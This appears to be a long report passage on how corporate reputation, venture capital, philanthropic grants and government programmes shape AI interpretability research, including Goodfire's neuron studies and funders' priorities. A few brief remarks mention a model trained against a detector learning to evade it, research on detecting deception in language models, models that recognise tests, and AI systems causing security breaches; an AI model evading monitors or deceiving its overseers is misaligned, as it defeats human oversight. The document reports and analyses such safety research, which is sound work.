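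Defenders of reputational rewards can reply that these rewards lead companies to fund some work that nobody else would. Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves the company $4 million on monitoring. A company that counted only the savings would not do it. If the project also brings $8 million worth of recruits and goodwill, the company gains $2 million, and everyone else gets the published method for free. Universities and charities fund other interpretability research, but some work, such as looking inside an unreleased frontier model, is possible only at the company that built it.

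The reply is right that a selfish motive can pay for useful research. But in this example, the $8 million depends on what people believe about the project, and they may believe it works when it doesn't. Concern for reputation therefore leads companies to fund more interpretability research, but doesn't ensure that it is the right kind. Independent tests help, because a method that fails in public is less useful for the company's image.

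### Publishing and withholding

Publishing lets a company get help from outsiders. After Anthropic described its work on SAEs, other groups reproduced it, built better versions and eventually exposed its weaknesses, all at their own expense. Publishing also supports what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a leading lab adopts better practices and its rivals feel pressure to follow.

Rivals can use the same methods to improve their own products. In his essay, Amodei wants competitors to invest more in interpretability but also wants Anthropic to gain a unique advantage from it. A company could pursue both aims by publishing general methods and keeping their most profitable applications private. Discoveries about how models work can also help other developers build more capable ones, as the discovery of induction heads did. This gives a safety-minded lab another reason to withhold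 some results.

Publishing embarrassing results is a harder test of a company's openness. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with SAEs, but they reflected badly on a research method, not on Gemini. Anthropic took a greater risk when it disclosed that steering made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave about 8% of the time, because customers could buy that model. The disclosure may also have helped the company by showing that its auditors were competent.

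Anthropic also left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. METR's reviewers saw them, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to keep such examples private, such as security, but readers of the public report got a more favourable picture. This case concerned monitoring in general, and outsiders would rarely learn of an interpretability finding that a company kept entirely to itself.

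A stock-market listing could make companies more cautious about what they publish. Once Anthropic is listed, a paper showing that its main product hides its intentions could lower the share price and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Securities law might force the company to disclose some findings, but it protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second kind of prospectus covering risks to the public.

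## Venture-funded interpretability startups

A large AI company can pay for interpretability research out of its other business, but a startup that does little else usually has to sell shares to venture capital funds, which hope to resell them within a few years for many times the price. Goodfire, the best-known of these startups, sells practical tools, but in late 2026 it also published some of the most ambitious claims in the field, even though venture investors might seem likely to want tools that customers will buy soon.

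### How venture capital sets a deadline

A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, and it expects most of its startups to fail or do only moderately well. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of 20 startups and wants to triple its $200 million. If ten fail and eight return only their $10 million, the last two must together return $520 million, or 26 times what the fund invested in them. A startup that was certain to double in value would be little help, so the fund needs companies with some chance of being sold or listed on the stock market at a huge valuation.

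A startup's funding round typically lasts a year or two, and before the money runs out the company has to persuade new investors that it is worth more than it was in the last round. Growing revenue is the best evidence, but well-known customers or a striking research result can also help. A company with none of these may have to raise money at a lower valuation, sell itself or close.

Goodfire has raised money quickly. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, it announced its first large round, of $50 million, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic joined in what Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. On 5 February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led this round, according to Goodfire's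 *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the new investors. Ben's Bites' *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, citing Bloomberg, puts the company's total funding at $209 million.

If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, the investors in the 2026 round paid $150 million for 12% of the company. Suppose they want ten times that, or $1.5 billion, and that later rounds dilute their stake by 30% as Goodfire issues new shares. They would then own 12% × 0.7 = 8.4%, so the company would have to sell for $1.5 billion / 0.084, or about $18 billion. The size of the stake cancels out, which gives a general formula:

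exit value = M × V / (1 − d)

Here M is the multiple the investors want, V is the valuation including the new money, and d is the later dilution. If the $1.25 billion excludes the new money, V is $1.4 billion and the required exit rises to $20 billion. At a V of $1.25 billion, investors who wanted only to triple their money would need an exit of about $5.4 billion. Each successful round raises the exit that the next investors need. Those who bought in at $5 billion and also wanted ten times their money would need about $71 billion.

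Investors have a reason to back an ambitious plan even if it will probably fail, because a company that could explain and redesign any AI model might be worth $18 billion, while a business that sells cheap probes is unlikely to be worth that much.

Investors may also be backing a person. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* attributes the firm's earlier investments to "community & long-term conviction". Work-Bench had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. Investors who trust a founder may let him choose the research, at least for a while. But Work-Bench was congratulating a company it partly owned, so it was unlikely to mention any pressure it had applied.

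### What the startups sell

Goodfire's main product is a platform for finding out what a model has learned, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. The company's researchers also use the platform and work on it with customers, so part of the business resembles consulting. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners. It doesn't disclose its revenue or how much any partner pays.

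One use of interpretability is debugging. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho discusses the version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively in 2025. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before its release that something was "off", and Ho thinks good debugging tools might have let them trace this suspicion to a particular change in the model. Nobody tested this at the time, so it remains a plausible sales argument for such tools.

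Goodfire has also used interpretability during training. It looks for unwanted behaviour inside the model and adjusts the parts responsible, and it reports halving one language model's hallucinations (invented facts) this way. A customer can check such a result without caring how the model works. A known danger is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade the detector instead of changing its behaviour, which would make the detector less useful for monitoring.

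The other half of the business is scientific discovery. Some models trained on biological data predict better than human experts, so they may have learned things that no scientist knows. Goodfire studied a model that Prima Mente, one of its partners, had trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. The researchers found what they describe as a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had earlier co-written the study in which grandmasters learned new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero.

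This commercial work has a lot in common with the ambitious goal, because a probe can't find a biomarker nobody has thought of. Biology also gives researchers clearer answers to check their methods against than language models usually do. When Goodfire examined Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genetics model, it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations, and biologists already had good independent evidence for that tree.

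Among other startups, Guide Labs builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start. Martian sells software that sends each request to a suitable model, and studies models' internals partly to predict which will do best. Leap Laboratories, like Goodfire, applies interpretability to scientific data. Several other well-known groups are nonprofits, including FAR.AI, EleutherAI, Transluce and Timaeus. They have no shares to sell, so they don't need to be acquired or go public, but they still have to satisfy their donors.

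### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. That summer, OpenAI's staff had been struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI would have been buying a company partly owned by Anthropic, its main rival.

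At a price of $5 billion, the investors in the February round could have made about four times their money in less than a year. For that return, Goodfire would have needed only to find one rich buyer that badly wanted its people and methods, without building a large business first. OpenAI still treated Goodfire as an outside company on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four independent assessors of OpenAI's safety work.

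The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata studies whether people can understand neural networks in general, whereas OpenAI's urgent, practical problem might have led it to look for a good monitoring tool.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenges the superposition hypothesis, the main reason researchers had turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. It argues that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts together, so researchers can study the neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

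Cammarata began with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which he and Chris Olah had found some of the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another famous case, information about cars seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. The superposition account requires later neurons to recover that information, but when he looked again, he found that none did.

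Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were the main cause of hard-to-interpret neurons, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things together.

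He also examined the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2's neurons, which he had started, found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much more interpretable networks have become.

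Many neurons that seem to have several functions may have a single function that has broadened. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these functions were unrelated. The explanation is appealing, but it depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata says his 90% figure changes with that choice and with how many weak activations he includes, and he warns against treating it as precise.

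### The measurements on neurons

A more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied another Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a piece of text) to a few of many small networks called "experts".

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If most neurons contribute little at any moment, researchers have far fewer to explain.

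They then traced what made each neuron active and what its output did later in the network. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several roles, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responded to tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

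The last two results are impressive because a vague description would probably fail both tests. The 95% result is less impressive because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado. The misleading examples in AxBench made its test harder.

A complete account of a network also has to combine many descriptions. If an explanation depends on ten of them, and each is independently 95% likely to be right, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are. Researchers can catch the errors with further experiments, but a real answer involves far more than ten neurons.

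### What sceptics and other researchers found

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured that number in 23 open models. For each one, the pseudonymous researchers found how many neurons it needed per token to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to support Goodfire. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models they tested, though by only 1.4 times in one of them.

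A network can therefore become sparser in percentage terms and still be harder to explain. At one second per description, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 descriptions for a single token. AI agents could read them much faster, but researchers would then have to trust the agents' summary.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2%. Goodfire had left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. When the researchers counted that expert's neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the necessary share down to 12%. These corrections make the result weaker but don't overturn it. The researchers had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

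Others objected to the essay's larger conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against other sceptics, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the field's prospects.

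Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. A person could know what every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract requires. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praises the work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help with new and unexpected behaviour. A model's loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to such behaviour. If a model lies once in a million replies, switching off the neurons responsible would hardly change its average loss. The writer also notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the methods work on models with secret architectures.

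Some independent support came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's calculations as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so finding readable neurons does not mean that each fact has its own neuron.

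*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested how useful neurons are in practice. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But neurons are already in the model, so researchers can use them without training a second network or collecting labels.

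### Whether investors changed the research

Goodfire told investors in February 2026 that it would keep doing basic research, and it did. The company paid for a long essay on an old image-recognition network, which would be unlikely if investors simply pushed startups toward quick, practical results. Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, was moving toward immediate safety needs during the same year.

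Venture money alone didn't produce this line of research, though. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit, with showing a year earlier that circuits made of neurons could be both small and accurate. Other academic work had suggested the same. Goodfire's funding probably let it study more neurons in larger models, but its investors may have chosen the company because its founders were already ambitious.

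The incentives may have more effect on how a startup presents its findings. A company that needs investors to believe an $18 billion exit is possible gains more from saying that networks are "already clean" than from saying that they are somewhat less messy than expected. Cammarata included caveats that someone focused on selling the result would have left out, and the incentive doesn't show that he exaggerated for money. Still, outside tests are especially valuable when a result could raise the valuation of the company that published it.

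Goodfire's research also shows signs of pressure toward useful products. The work it listed in June 2026 included a way to predict what a model will learn from its training data and a monitor for models that recognise tests. It also listed a study of why larger models learn more, so the company was still working on basic questions. Six months of papers is a short record, and researchers may have started some of them before the February funding round.

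Goodfire has not yet had a bad year, so it is unclear whether its basic research would survive one. If the $150 million lasts two years, the company will need new investors, a buyer or enough revenue by early 2028. If it dropped its study of neurons but kept its biology and monitoring work, that would be much clearer evidence of investor pressure than anything it has published so far.

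## Philanthropic grants and fellowships

A charitable foundation doesn't have to sell anything, so it can pay for interpretability research that no investor or AI company would support. Its staff usually start from a view about what could go wrong with AI when they decide which research to fund. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest. It mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and under that name it published an unusually detailed list of the interpretability work it wanted to fund.

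### From a view of risk to a list of topics

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) starts from the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. The funder considered two situations. In the first, AI agents become about as capable as human office workers within a few years, and developers need ways to test and monitor them. In the second, AI far exceeds human ability. Many current safety methods work only while an AI can't outsmart the people checking it, so the funder also wanted "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

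The first situation favours pragmatic interpretability and the second favours ambitious work, so the funder's view of risk did not decide between them. Its staff made much of that choice when they drew up a list of 21 research areas, putting a star beside the topics they were most eager to fund and a dagger beside those for which they set a high bar. They advised anyone considering several topics to avoid those marked with a dagger.

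Eight of the 21 topics concern interpretability or closely related work. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a longer guide to the call, explains what the staff were looking for in each. The classification below is this report's, not the funder's. A topic is pragmatic if success means doing well on a practical task compared with rival methods, and ambitious if success means a better account of how networks compute. It is mixed if a proposal could aim at either kind of success or would serve both.

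| Topic in the 2025 call | Priority | What the funder wanted | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Progress on a realistic task, compared with the best black-box methods | Pragmatic |
| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | Probes that catch bad actions, compared with strong baselines | Pragmatic |
| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Ways round a named weakness of SAEs | Ambitious |
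| Toy models | Ordinary | Small networks, fully reverse-engineered or used to explain a puzzle in large ones | Ambitious |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | A new kind of language model that is easier to interpret | Ambitious |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Standard tests based on theory or on a practical use | Mixed |
| Externalizing reasoning | Ordinary | Small models that do more of their reasoning in writing | Mixed |
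| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | The probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling | Mixed |

Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to pay for ambitious work, but it starred none of the ambitious topics and marked one, transparent architectures, with a dagger. The staff explained that work on such architectures had long had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that the funder might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Seven months after applications closed, OpenAI published its sparse models, a project that would have fallen under this topic. The funder's caution may still have been right, given what such models cost to train. But it could also have rejected a good idea because nobody on the staff could judge it.

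Some of the funder's requirements work against habits that academic publishing encourages. Applicants had to compare their methods with strong baselines, and the funder's staff suggested checking probes against randomised networks. The staff also invited research into why interpretability methods fail at practical tasks, and preferred new ideas about features to small improvements in SAE scores. Applications closed less than three weeks after Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with SAEs, so the funder had probably already decided to look beyond SAEs.

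### Applying, and applying again

Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. The staff then invited promising applicants to submit a full plan and budget, preferably within six weeks, and aimed to decide about two months later. They expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, mostly on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Projects would typically last six months to two years.

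If each step takes the full time, about four months pass between the first message and a decision. A researcher with a two-year grant who wants to avoid a gap in her salary would have to apply again after 20 months, using whatever results she has by then. With a six-month grant, she would have to apply after two months. A renewal may go faster than a first application, but she would still need results early, which favours quick projects such as probes.

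Larger organisations have more freedom. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab known for its work on controlling untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Neither grant is mainly for interpretability, but they show how a trusted group can get enough money to run a slow project alongside quicker ones.

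The $40 million planned for the public call was about 11% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the funder usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. The stars and daggers are good evidence of what its staff preferred, but they don't show where most of the money went.

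In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call that seeks founders for new AI safety organisations and offers a bounty for successful referrals. In the 2025 call, new organisations had faced a higher bar than other applicants. A funder that chooses founders instead of projects decides between ambitious and pragmatic work mostly by choosing whom to trust, as some venture investors do. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead what the funder calls rigorous alignment research.

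### Schmidt Sciences and the smaller funds

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, published two funding calls in 2026 that would suit quite different interpretability researchers. The first, a pilot programme on interpretability, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that detect deception in language models or steer models away from it, and the tools had to outperform methods that don't use the model's weights.

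The exclusions make this a pragmatic call for proposals. Schmidt Sciences would not consider projects on better ways to train SAEs unless the researchers also tested the effect on monitoring or steering. Work on predicting how models generalise, on general auditing tools or on scientific discovery had to connect explicitly to deception. Goodfire's search for Alzheimer's biomarkers would not have qualified, and neither would much of the basic research at Anthropic.

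The question is still hard within those limits. Schmidt Sciences counts selective omission and misplaced confidence as deception, which goes beyond the "knowing falsehoods" that FAR.AI's probes are meant to detect. A successful steering method should change only the intended behaviour and work in realistic tests. The foundation also welcomed evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based methods, a result that academic reviewers might not find exciting.

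Good progress in the pilot may lead to a much larger investment. The foundation will have some evidence on whether deception tools work, but not on whether the same money would have achieved more in ambitious research, because it didn't fund any.

Schmidt Sciences' other call, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, again for one to three years. The topics included why models learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations and how people could oversee AI that exceeds their own abilities. The foundation was most interested in large projects that, if successful, "would change what the field believes is possible". It didn't require every method to beat a black-box alternative, so a researcher who wanted to reverse-engineer a network had a better chance of funding under this call, provided she could argue that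 her work would reduce risk.

Schmidt Sciences also wanted proposals to be specific. It warned that they often fail because they promise to "explore" something, propose a benchmark without showing that it measures what matters, or don't explain what people would learn if the project failed. That last requirement can be difficult for ambitious researchers who try to understand a network fully. If they fail, the method may have been bad, the network too complex, or two years too short.

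Smaller funds tend to specify less about the research they support. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, with applications due by 31 October 2026. It gave priority to projects built around AI whose members wanted to take part in person. These criteria matter more for this fund than whether a project studies circuits or probes. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, which could pay for a replication or a study of a toy model but hardly for a team. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warned in 2026 that the fund was in transition and that its payments might be late, a serious problem for someone living on a small grant.

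### Grants from AI companies

AI companies also fund outside researchers, and their calls for proposals tend to reflect their own products and concerns. After releasing its open-weight Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people studying the safety of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project was to improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while improving its ability to attack them as little as possible.

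Credits can't pay a salary, but they can help a university researcher who already has one. They also make some experiments cheaper than others. A researcher who can train models for free has a reason to study what training does to them, even if she would learn more by spending the same $50,000 on an assistant to examine circuits. The company did say its list of topics was deliberately incomplete, so applicants could suggest other uses.

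Companies have less control over a call for proposals when they share it with other funders. In 2026 Google DeepMind and Google.org joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency, to offer about $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice to researchers, lists awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million for projects of one to two years. Almost everyone who expects to use AI agents shares Google's interest in the subject.

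The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could be much more important. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible. Its interests include biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, which could cover interpretability. An interpretability group funded by the foundation might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about OpenAI's models, even if nobody at the foundation asked it not to.

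### Mentors and newcomers

Many people enter the field through short fellowships rather than a doctorate. In MATS, one of the best-known programmes, established researchers run "streams" and supervise the fellows in them. A fellow in a lie-detection stream learns to build datasets and choose baselines, while one in a reverse-engineering stream learns to trace circuits. Each will probably find it easier to get a job doing the same kind of work afterwards.

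*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects and mentor streams offered by MATS and three similar programmes, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who wrote it after applying for many such positions, calls a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu" because a senior researcher is betting on what will matter. A mentor who abandons ambitious work can offer different projects to the next group of fellows, so a change of opinion among a few dozen mentors could reach newcomers well before universities change whom they hire.

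However, fellows don't always follow the priorities of the institution that pays them. While Anthropic's interpretability team was moving toward immediate safety needs, people in the Anthropic Fellows Program worked on basic questions about neurons and on an improved Jacobian lens. This may be because a company doesn't depend on its fellows to finish an audit before the next release.

Some fellowships train grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream led by Jake Mendel, a grantmaker who used to do interpretability research at Apollo Research. Under his guidance, fellows investigate grants and assess incoming proposals. They may also draft a section of a future call for proposals, after reading the literature and consulting outside experts. A fellow's summary of what interpretability needs could therefore influence which work other newcomers are paid to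 do a year later. Coefficient Giving has a practical reason to train grantmakers. In a 2026 notice for more than ten jobs, it described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained", with around $1 billion to allocate that year across AI safety and biological risks.

### Expert funders and the proposals they receive

One of the main arguments for this kind of philanthropy is that it employs specialist staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that most people had advised her and Moskovitz to focus on their passions, which didn't get them very far. They helped create a staff to compare causes and recommend grants, which could also serve other donors. A grantmaker like Mendel can recognise a weak baseline or a rediscovered method that a generalist would miss.

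The same expertise can narrow what a funder supports. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The guide cites Mendel's own work on how features are arranged inside a network. This shows that the funder knew the subject in depth, but also that the people who choose the topics can be close to one part of the field.

Critics worry that applicants write what they think funders want to read. The 2025 call gave applicants some reason to do so, since the staff said they might ask them to connect their projects to the funder's two motivations. Schmidt Sciences puts fit with its research agenda first among its selection criteria. A researcher who wants to know how a network does arithmetic might add an experiment on deception to get the grant. The experiment could be the most useful part of her project, or it could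 waste six months of her time. It is hard to know how often researchers change their proposals this way, because funders see only the final version.

Funders reply that they can back unusual work, and Coefficient Giving's faster procedure may help it do so. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after a first conversation.

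Requiring fewer approvals favours unusual ideas. Suppose each reviewer independently likes a conventional proposal with probability 0.8 and an unusual one with probability 0.3. If four reviewers must agree, the conventional proposal succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and the unusual one 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), a ratio of about 50 to 1. If only two must agree, the chances are 64% and 9%, or about 7 to 1. Requiring fewer approvals also lets through more unusual ideas that are bad.

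Several independent funders would help more. With only one funder, the researcher with the unusual idea has a 9% chance of a grant, however quickly it decides. If she could apply to five, and each had a 9% chance of accepting and decided independently, the probability of at least one grant would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. Grantmakers' judgements are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. She would also have to write five proposals.

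### Depending on one funder

Interpretability researchers outside companies and universities come close to depending on a single funder. According to estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2025. If it had halved its giving, the others would have had to more than double theirs to make up the loss. Its share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are growing. These are rough figures for AI safety as a whole, and they count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

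Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Having more donors protects researchers if one loses interest, but it does less to protect an unpopular research topic, because the same staff still recommend the grants.

Such a funder can change direction quickly, as a case from another field shows. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later the funder announced that it was closing the whole programme, its Forecasting Fund. It promised to finish assessing the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than it had announced. Applicants had designed projects for a funder that was about to leave the subject. If Coefficient Giving lost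 confidence in, say, the search for better features, researchers on that topic could face the same problem, and few other funders could replace the money.

Funders can also run short of money at the same time. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted relayed Claude's estimate of a 10% chance and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds another of the main grant programmes, have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and lab employees do. A research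 group with grants from three of these sources might therefore lose all three at once.

Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding could be worth far less if AI stalled. That argument is more convincing for pragmatic work on the next generation of models than for attempts to understand networks fully. If AI progress slowed, those attempts would have more time to succeed but would be losing the funding they need to continue.

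## Government research programmes

Unlike foundations, which can drop a topic within weeks if their staff change their minds, government agencies have to justify their spending to politicians, usually a year or more in advance, and later show results. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to develop technology for the US military, began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and its records show how an official aim becomes a research goal.

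### From an aim to a schedule

Soldiers and intelligence analysts would soon depend on AI systems that couldn't explain their decisions, and DARPA wanted them to know when to trust those systems. The agency spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies. In August 2016 it published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and research began in May 2017.

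The call turned the aim into deliverables with set dates. Development teams had to demonstrate their systems after 6 and 12 months, on problems they had chosen themselves, and undergo a first formal evaluation in months 14 to 16. After that, they would be evaluated yearly on problems set by the government, with finished software due at the end. Each team also had to send DARPA a monthly technical report and have a site visit at least once a year. DARPA offered contracts and similar agreements, but no grants.

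DARPA had its own deadlines because Congress approves its budget every year. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists what the XAI programme would do each year and gives a reason for the requested increase in funding. A task such as "Evaluate the performance of the initial prototype systems" suits this kind of document because an official can check a year later whether it was done. A goal such as "Find out how networks represent concepts" would first have to be divided into smaller steps.

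How a programme affects slow research depends on how long the programme lasts. Suppose a project has a 10% chance each year of producing a result that an outsider would recognise as important. The chance of at least one such result is 10% after one year, 34% after four years (1 − 0.9⁴) and 65% after ten. An official who must report success within a year will sensibly prefer a project that is nearly certain to produce a modest demonstration.

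DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances" and excluded research that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice. Teams could propose technology as ambitious as they liked, provided they had a prototype to test in just over a year.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

XAI's budget was $17.4 million for the 2018 fiscal year and $18.8 million for 2019, with $26.1 million requested for 2020, according to the budget exhibit. These figures leave out the programme's first months and its last year. One team, led by Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million. Twelve contracts of that size would total $96 million, while four years at the average of the three budget figures would total $83 million. The true total was probably near these estimates, and therefore less than Goodfire raised in February 2026 alone.

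Gunning and Aha describe twelve research teams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Eleven built explainable systems, and one, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. Some systems sorted images, video and other data for analysts, and others controlled simulated vehicles or played strategy games.

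David Gunning created the programme and ran it until 2019. He and his co-author explain that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that people could use. The intended users were analysts deciding whether to follow up an alert, or operators deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

This makes user-facing explanation a third goal, separate from the ambitious and pragmatic ones. A researcher can explain a decision well enough for an analyst without understanding most of the network, and a probe may detect lies without giving anyone an explanation.

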